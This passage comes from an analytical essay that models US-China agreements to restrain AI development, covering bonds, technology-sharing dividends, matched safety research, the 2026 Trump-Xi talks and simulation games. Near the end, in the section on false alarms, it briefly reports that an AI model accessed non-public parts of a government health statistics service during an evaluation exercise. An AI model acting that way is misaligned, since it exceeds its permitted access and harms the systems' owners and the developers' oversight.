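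When the dividend grows more slowly than the temptation, other terms must make up the difference for the condition to hold. If the dividend starts at 1 and grows by 20% a period, the condition holds through date 6 instead of date 4. This also reduces the bond needed at date 10 from 83.5 to 67.6, but the bond must still grow by about half each period in the long run.

The money or technology for a dividend to both states has to come from something that cooperation produces. By date 10, the growing dividend is worth 12.8 a period to each state, slightly more than the 12.4 that cooperation is otherwise worth. The states cannot create this by paying each other, because what one gains the other loses. Such transfers can still help when only one state is strongly tempted to break out. With constant stakes, a discount factor of 0.6, and temptation and the value of cooperation both at 2, a state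 could pay its rival at most 0.4 a period before it preferred to break out itself. That payment would raise the temptation its rival could resist from 3 to 3.6.

### Technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study one such source. Their draft is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. In their model, two states, a leader and a laggard, do AI research. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and has some chance of producing transformative AI, which ends the contest in favour of the state that made the discovery. Research also causes accidents that harm both states.

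Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race. The laggard gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

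Whether the bargain works can depend on how far behind the laggard is. In one numerical example, it works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of winning. At three or more, the leader fears the laggard too little to share. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 per period, the bargain failed at every gap because the leader had too little to fear. A larger final prize can therefore make this bargain easier to reach.

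More valuable ordinary discoveries have the opposite effect. A discovery is worth twice as much to a leader that keeps it as to one that shares it, and a higher value also gives the laggard more reason to do its own research. Above a certain value, no bargain is possible, whatever the gap between leader and laggard.

Paying the laggard in money is simpler, but it can fail where sharing technology works. A laggard can take a lump sum and race anyway. Regular payments can also fail because the laggard falls further behind while it isn't racing, and the leader may eventually have no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and prefers to race while it still can, so the deal fails. Stafford and Trager found this problem when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. Sharing technology avoids it by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race, though in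 other cases only payments work.

The bargain can sometimes hold without monitoring. For some parameter values, secret research would cost the laggard more than it gains, because the laggard receives the leader's older discoveries anyway. If the laggard cannot observe the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule, but a long stretch without new discoveries may leave it with nothing to share and end the bargain.

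The main limitation is that only the laggard holds back, while the leader continues towards transformative AI and continues to have accidents. Under a mutual pause, the leader would have no new discoveries to share, so the dividend would have to come from wider use of existing systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such benefits are likely even if capabilities stop advancing, and that an agreement could include sharing them.

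### What the nuclear bargain achieved

The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Many states without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The superpowers then revised the draft, and the final text promised the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

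About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to civilian assistance, along with other causes such as protection by nuclear-armed allies. They also report Dane Swango's objection that the United States did not commit itself to helping states that renounced weapons, and that it shared technology with some states outside the treaty.

Scholars disagree about whether the assistance restrained or spread weapons capability. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that even training nuclear scientists or supplying research reactors made states more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them. According to Stafford and Trager, Kroenig, as well as Brown and Kaplow, also found evidence that technical assistance encouraged proliferation. Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely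 Lead to Proliferation*.

Nuclear assistance may make a weapon easier to build and also give a state a reason not to try, because it could lose that assistance by trying. Stafford and Trager cite Fuhrmann's finding that states in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. They also cite Rebecca Gibbons's finding that the prospect of assistance persuaded some states to join the treaty. Most major suppliers began requiring non-proliferation commitments after India's nuclear explosion in 1974.

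Civilian nuclear assistance can deter proliferation only if suppliers make it depend on restraint, and they often seem to have had other aims. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found support for his argument that suppliers used them to strengthen strategic relationships, and very little for the view that non-proliferation explained them. A supplier that wants to keep an ally may go on helping it despite suspicious behaviour.

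An AI bargain between the United States and China would be harder in one respect, because each would be strengthening its most capable rival, whereas the nuclear powers mostly offered technology to weaker states.

### Access, revenue and joint projects

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that states or companies could share: the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the income from them. It focuses mainly on poorer countries, but also considers a dominant United States offering rivals limited benefits to reassure them.

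A provider that runs the model on its own computers can easily withdraw a recipient's remote access. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) suggests further limits, such as offering models one to three generations old, restricting them to particular uses, or slowing them down. If AI development continues at an agreed pace, each new generation can raise the value of access. But the recipient must trust the provider not to cut off access for unrelated reasons. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around such benefits could end up more vulnerable than before.

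A share of revenue also grows automatically if revenue does. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of world economic output. To serve as a cooperation dividend, the payments would need to start much earlier and depend on restraint.

An unconditional promise to share the winnings lowers T, because the winner keeps less, and raises S, because the loser gets something. Giving the loser slightly more than 6% of strategic control would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma at Z = 8 into a stag hunt. But money is a poor substitute for control. Justen also doubts that any such promise would stay credible as one state approached a decisive advantage, since that state could break nearly all its commitments with few consequences. China might therefore demand a share of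 power, such as model weights or a veto over important decisions.

The prospect of compensation could also encourage a state to speed up its AI programme to bargain for more. Governments could reduce this incentive by fixing the shares early, though a state that later caught up would want to renegotiate them.

In a joint project, both sides contribute to the benefit and both lose it if they stop cooperating. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for a joint safety laboratory and a multinational AGI consortium as ways to attract signatories. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes a hypothetical laboratory, OpenSeek, that would recruit leading researchers from the United States and China. The commentary presents the leakage of ideas between the two countries as an advantage because it would speed up joint progress. After a breach, though, the researchers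 would take home what they had learned.

Political support for these benefits is limited. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour talks between the two countries but would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda.

### How a dividend can backfire

Shared technology may help its recipient break out. In the growth example, if each unit of dividend also adds 3 to temptation, the dividend has to start at 0.33 instead of 0.22. If each unit adds 9 or more, no dividend is large enough, because it increases temptation at least as much as it increases deterrence.

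Shared computing power is especially risky. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* calls access to chips the most important ingredient in AI development. In Gan's model, restraint lasts until month 18.9 if the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. If that figure is 27% and the follower relies correspondingly less on the leader's ideas, restraint lasts until month 8.0. At 42%, it ends at month 2.5. States can limit this risk by sharing finished services instead of chips or training methods, and by choosing applications with little military use.

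A larger pie may also be more tempting to seize. In Delgado-Vega and Lee's model, joint contributions made each player's share more valuable until players gained more by seizing part of the pie than by adding to it. A fund that accumulated for years would create the same temptation if one state could take it. Regular payments that each state spends as it receives them leave less to seize, and some benefits, such as a lower risk of catastrophe, cannot be seized.

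Unequal benefits renew the concern for relative gains. If a state subtracts k times its rival's payoff from its own, an equal dividend of D is worth only (1 − k)D to it. At k = 0.5, the growing dividend would have to start at 0.44, even if temptation stayed at 2, and a state that received half as much as its rival would value the dividend at nothing. Equal shares and the choice of benefit both help. If a state is concerned about relative gains because it fears coercion, a rival's larger share of new medicines matters less than a larger share of computing power. Money falls between the two because a government can spend it on either.

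Finally, a benefit does not deter a breach if the state keeps it afterwards. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that a recipient of missile technology can keep, use and spread the knowledge after a single transfer. The same is true of model weights and money already paid. A supplier can still withhold the next instalment, so these benefits work best in small, regular portions whose value depends on what follows. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, for example, a laggard that breaches keeps the discoveries it has received but loses later ones.

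### Matched safety research

Safety research avoids most of these problems. It can lower a risk that both states share, gives neither much of a lead, and does not necessarily make a breakout easier. Some safety techniques may also improve capability, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

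*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates what such a term could add to a pause. In Gan's main example, the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. Under matched safety research, the follower commits to the leader's level of effort, inspectors verify this, and the follower's knowledge grows as fast as the leader's. The commitment ends if either state breaks out. In the model, safety research does not speed up capability growth, so the commitment would not change how long the follower needs to catch up after a secret breakout.

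Matched research lowers the risk of catastrophe from a 36-month mutual pause and the development that follows from 2.3% to 1.6%, a 32% cut when calculated from the unrounded figures. The cut is 22% for a 12-month pause and 39% for a 24-month one. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme.

Gan then applies the 32% cut to the risk in the agreement game, where mutual restraint carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 6.8%, with these effects:

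| | Without matched research | With matched research |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from mutual restraint (C) | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Temptation (T − C) | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Value of cooperation (C − R) | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Shortest response window that supports restraint | 6.89 months | 5.44 months |
| Last month at which restraint holds | 18.9 | 25.5 |

A small rise in C has a large effect because it makes a breakout less attractive, so less monitoring is enough to deter it, and also makes cooperation more valuable, so the states are willing to pay for more monitoring. Each percentage point by which matched research lowers the 10% risk extends restraint by about two months. If the risk fell to 5%, restraint would last until month 29.2.

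Inspectors would have to check the safety programme as well as the pause. The agreement would still last longer than it would without matched research if the extra checks raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27%. Gan suggests the added cost could be small if the same inspections covered both. However, counting safety researchers or measuring the computing power they use would not show whether their work was good.

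Matched research matters more if AI develops slowly. Gan also considers a case in which full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18. The risk after a 36-month pause is then 10.3%, most of it from the follower's programme, and matched research lowers it to 1.5%. Restraint lasts until month 31.7 instead of 19.1, which covers every date at which a breakout could succeed before the pause ends.

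Sharing safety results could help further, especially if the first country to finish does not remove the danger from the other's programme. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and both programmes then run to completion, the risk is 94% when the follower relies on its own slower safety research and 47% when it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, likewise ranks safety effort above the length of the delay as a goal of a slowdown.

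Gan assumes that matched research makes only mutual restraint safer, but states keep what they have learned, and the same knowledge might also make a breakout safer. If it lowered the risk from 20% to 18% when one country races, T would rise by 0.1 and temptation would return to about 0.7. Restraint would still last until about month 22, because cooperation would remain more valuable than before. A larger reduction in risk could cancel the benefit.

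The dividend from matched research grows with the stakes, since a catastrophe would destroy more, but it may not grow fast enough to keep up with temptation. In Gan's example, strategic control is worth 4 and the dividend is about 0.1. If control were worth 8, the dividend would be 0.16, but temptation without matched research would triple from 0.7 to 2.1. Restraint would then last until about month 11 without matched research and month 17 with it. Doubling the value of control would shorten restraint by about eight months, which is more than the six or so that matched research would still add.

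## How far the models fit the United States and China

Bonds, dividends and matched safety research are provisions for an agreement that limits AI development. As of early December 2026, the United States and China had no such agreement, though they had set up ways to talk about AI and, by the American account, had reached an understanding about its military use.

### The record in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI shortly before the Washington summit, as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

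At the Washington summit, the two leaders agreed to continue this dialogue and create a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's official list of outcomes, also includes a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

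Neither government has explained how the incident channel will work. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

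The published outcomes do not limit computing power, training runs or the speed of development, and they include no inspections or penalties. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the administration was tightening its chip controls.

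The two governments also describe their agreements differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Agenda | Risks and benefits, including tests of advanced models before release and human control | Risks and benefits, with no specific areas |
| Military AI | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |

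The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses only the term "AI".

The difference over military AI is more important. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions, and it presents human control as something Xi called for, not something the two leaders agreed on. This does not show that Xi rejected the American version. But the public evidence for the agreement is mainly a television interview with Bessent, who referred first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" military actions, which would be a much weaker commitment.

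In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they were slowing AI development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Neither made this conditional on a Chinese slowdown, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. There is therefore little reciprocal restraint yet to erode, so a collapse of the talks would provide little evidence about whether growing stakes undermine restraint.

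### Simulated races, 2020 to 2024

There is no real agreement to study, so the nearest evidence about these two countries comes from people who have role-played them. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which four or more teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, compete to develop "radically transformative AI". It began as free-form role-play in 2018 and became a structured game the following year. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent expert asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen.

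In the games, companies usually sided with their own governments, so contests with many teams tended to become contests between an American bloc and a Chinese one. Cooperation was difficult and generally required governments to take control, through nationalisation in China or public-private partnerships in the United States. Even when teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Teams stole model weights or algorithmic secrets in every game.

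Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Over the years, the facilitators grew more worried that a race could lead to war. They also came to believe that a good outcome often depends on an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. Like a promise to share the winnings, such a guarantee would raise S and lower T.

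These findings are the facilitators' impressions, and their summary does not give the frequency of each pattern. The game was also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its rules may have made some of these outcomes more likely. A player who betrays an agreement also risks far less than a government would. The games are more useful for showing what formal models leave out than for estimating how likely an agreement is to fail.

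### One decision-maker per state

The models treat each state as a single player, but in the United States private companies build the technology and can disagree with the government about how fast to go. Trump minimized the need for a slowdown while Anthropic and OpenAI were announcing theirs. Governments are also divided internally. Bessent had voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he later played them down.

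Restraint is mostly harder to sustain when each state has several decision-makers. Suppose each state has five companies, each with a 5% chance per round of breaking the agreement without permission, and any breach ends restraint. The agreement then has only about a 60% chance of surviving each round, which reduces a discount factor of 0.8 to an effective 0.48. If temptation equals the value of cooperation, restraint requires a factor of at least 0.5, so it fails even though both governments want it to last. With four companies in each state, the effective factor would be 0.53 and restraint could just hold.

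Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that elections disrupted long-term American strategy in their games, while Chinese teams were generally more consistent. A government that expects its rival's next leader to abandon an agreement has less future cooperation to lose by breaking it.

Companies can slow down without waiting for their governments to agree. That may reduce the danger for a time, but it gives the rival state no reason to reciprocate unless the companies would otherwise speed up again.

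### Two players

More than two governments have an interest in AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an initiative led by China, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026). NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) notes that Trump and Xi also joined Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for the first summit of the United States, China and Russia.

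A third country that can build the most advanced AI makes restraint harder, as a third company does in the earlier models. Countries that cannot build it may make restraint easier by hosting inspectors or holding bonds. The two-player model is therefore a reasonable approximation while the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, but it would be too optimistic if others caught up.

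### Payoffs that both sides know

Neither government knows how much the other values winning, and public statements are a poor guide. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Taken literally, this implies that the United States places an enormous value on avoiding defeat, but he said it shortly before a summit, when there were reasons to sound tough.

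The governments may not know their own payoffs either. Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that states are usually still responding to the previous generation of AI while companies develop the next one, so officials may misjudge both the prize and the danger.

Uncertainty about payoffs can start a race in a stag hunt, but it can also preserve cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if each side thinks the other might prefer mutual restraint. American officials weaken that belief when they say that only victory matters. Xi's calls for human control might strengthen it, but he gives up little by making them, so they are weak evidence of his preferences.

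### Breaches that both sides can see

The grim trigger assumes that each state sees what the other did in the last round. The arrangements of 2026 include no inspections, and the incident channel relies on each government to report its own failures. Either state could therefore hide a breach, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

False alarms also make restraint harder to sustain. If each round carries a chance e that one state wrongly concludes the other has broken out, and racing then begins, the effective discount factor falls from d to d(1 − e). When d is 0.6 and the temptation equals the value of cooperation, restraint is sustainable only if the chance of a false alarm is at most one in six per round.

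An AI system that escapes its developer's control could easily cause a false alarm. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no common criteria for reporting incidents or shared understanding of how to respond. The channel could make false alarms less likely, but only if each side believes what the other tells it.

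Spying can reveal a secret breakout, but it can also give the spy the technology, as it often did in the simulation games.

### Restraint as a yes-or-no choice

In most of the models, a state can choose only between restraint and racing, but real governments could break an agreement by small degrees. *Escalating games* (Dubovik and Parakhonyak, 2018) shows how small breaches can lead to full conflict. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 0 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −5. If each side responds to a breach with permanent conflict, cooperation holds when the discount factor is at least 0.4.

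They then added a middle level of conflict and assumed that neither side could punish a breach with anything worse than the breach. A player who moves from cooperation to the middle level gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, which is worthwhile if the discount factor is below 0.5. Moving from the middle level to full conflict gains 2 and loses 2 in every later round, so the same threshold applies. At a discount factor of 0.45, for instance, two players who would have cooperated if their only choices were cooperation and full conflict instead reach full conflict in two steps.

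More levels can make this worse. Dubovik and Parakhonyak proved that, for any discount factor below 1, adding enough suitably chosen levels can prevent proportional punishment from sustaining any cooperation. In the payoffs they constructed for the proof, a small breach brings a large gain for its size. With the numbers above, a player whose breach covers a fraction s of the distance to full conflict gains 2s^(2/3) once and loses 3s in every later round.

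| Number of steps from cooperation to full conflict | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 |

The result seems to contradict Schelling, who thought intermediate steps would help because a small threat is easier to carry out than a large one. It also seems to contradict the earlier finding that restraint by degrees can prevent unravelling. The outcome depends on how quickly the gain from cheating shrinks as the breach gets smaller. If the gain shrinks faster than the harm, as in the games of Bernheim and Dasgupta, slight cheating is hardly worthwhile. If they shrink at the same rate, the threshold stays at 0.4 however many levels there are. Escalation occurs when the gain shrinks more slowly than the harm.

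Restraint can become easier or harder when the United States and China can choose intermediate levels of it. Such levels probably do no harm if a slightly larger training run produces only a slightly better model, but they are dangerous if the two countries are so close that a small lead could decide the contest.

Proportional responses are also common in practice. Dubovik and Parakhonyak mention the legal principle that a state's response should match the injury, and suggest that the US Congress might refuse to authorise a large military operation after a single cyberattack. The same problem could affect the understanding on military AI, because there are many degrees of human involvement between choosing every target and approving an entire operation in advance. Each side could reduce the human role slightly and justify it by pointing to the other side.

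An agreement can limit this risk by leaving large gaps between the permitted levels. In the model, escalation stops at a step where the loss from further conflict is large enough, if the players are patient. Letting punishment exceed the breach by only a fixed number of small steps does not solve the problem. Scaling the punishment to what the violator gained, as in an earlier model by Friedman and Samuelson, could solve it, but a government would then have to estimate that gain.

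### A game that continues after a decisive lead

Punishment requires a later round in which the rival can still act. Bessent's remark implies there might not be one, and Trump said in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins." If they are right, restraint is harder to sustain than the repeated game implies.

In the simulation games, teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so no single team won outright. If the real race went the same way, restraint would be easier than the officials' language implies, because a breakout would bring a smaller advantage. But when one bloc was clearly about to win, the other often attacked. A state considering a breakout would then have to fear war before it finished, even if nobody could punish it afterwards.

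### Old objections to such models

In *Anarchy, Egoism, and Third Images* (1986), a review of Robert Axelrod's book on tit for tat, the political scientist Joanne Gowa pointed out that a state may care about the gap between its own payoff and its rival's, while Axelrod's players care only about their own. The weight on the rival's payoff, introduced earlier, addresses this objection, but nobody knows how large it should be for the United States or China.

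Jervis argued in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* (1988) that game theory takes preferences as given, though where they come from may be the most important question. A model can show what follows if American leaders assign control of AI a payoff of 8 instead of 4, but not why they would, or whether a summit, an accident or an election might change their minds.

Jervis also noted that states may not agree on what counts as cooperation or defection. Washington describes its chip controls as a reasonable precaution, while Beijing could see them as the first move in a race. If each side thinks the other defected first, both can believe they are only retaliating.

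The usual defence is that a model can improve an argument without predicting events. To build one, an author must state assumptions that a verbal argument can leave vague, and others can then change one assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. Dubovik and Parakhonyak take this position, claiming only that their theory isolates one way in which cooperation could fail, not that it applies directly to the conflicts they mention. This defence is convincing as long as nobody treats the numbers as forecasts, but only evidence about the governments themselves could answer Jervis's point about preferences.

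### What the models can say about current proposals

The models can compare measures by showing which part of the problem each one affects.

| Measure | Likely effect on restraint in the models |
|---|---|
| Incident channel | Reduces false alarms but does not make a breakout less tempting |
| Exchange of testing methods | Raises C if it makes restrained development safer, but may also make racing safer |
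| Human involvement in military decisions | Reduces one danger of a race and is hard to verify |
| Military crisis communication | Makes a race less likely to end in war, which raises R |
| Inspected limit on development speed | Creates restraint and makes a breakout easier to detect |

Better crisis communication, in the fourth row, could be worthwhile even if it does nothing for restraint, because it could prevent a war. But if it makes racing safer, it also reduces the value of cooperation and slightly weakens the case for holding back. The two governments have so far accepted the first and fourth measures in principle and, by Bessent's account, the third. He also expected the dialogue to cover the second. Neither government has accepted the fifth, which is the only one that would limit the race.

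Limited technical exchanges may still be a realistic place to start. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two countries could begin by sharing nonsensitive information, though he warned that distrust could slow even this. Such exchanges would mainly help each side learn, while little is at stake, whether the other keeps its word.

The models cannot predict when an agreement would break down, because the calculated dates depend on illustrative values. They also cannot predict whether the governments would settle on mutual restraint or mutual racing when both are equilibria.

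The models suggest what to look for if the United States and China ever accept a limit that inspectors can check. If growing temptation is the main threat, violations should become more common after breakthroughs that make a lead more valuable. If the main threat is that the countries expect the agreement to break down, violations should begin before its end date, or before an election that could bring in a government opposed to it. If small breaches are the problem, each side is likely to exceed the limit by slightly more each time, while claiming only to be matching the other.
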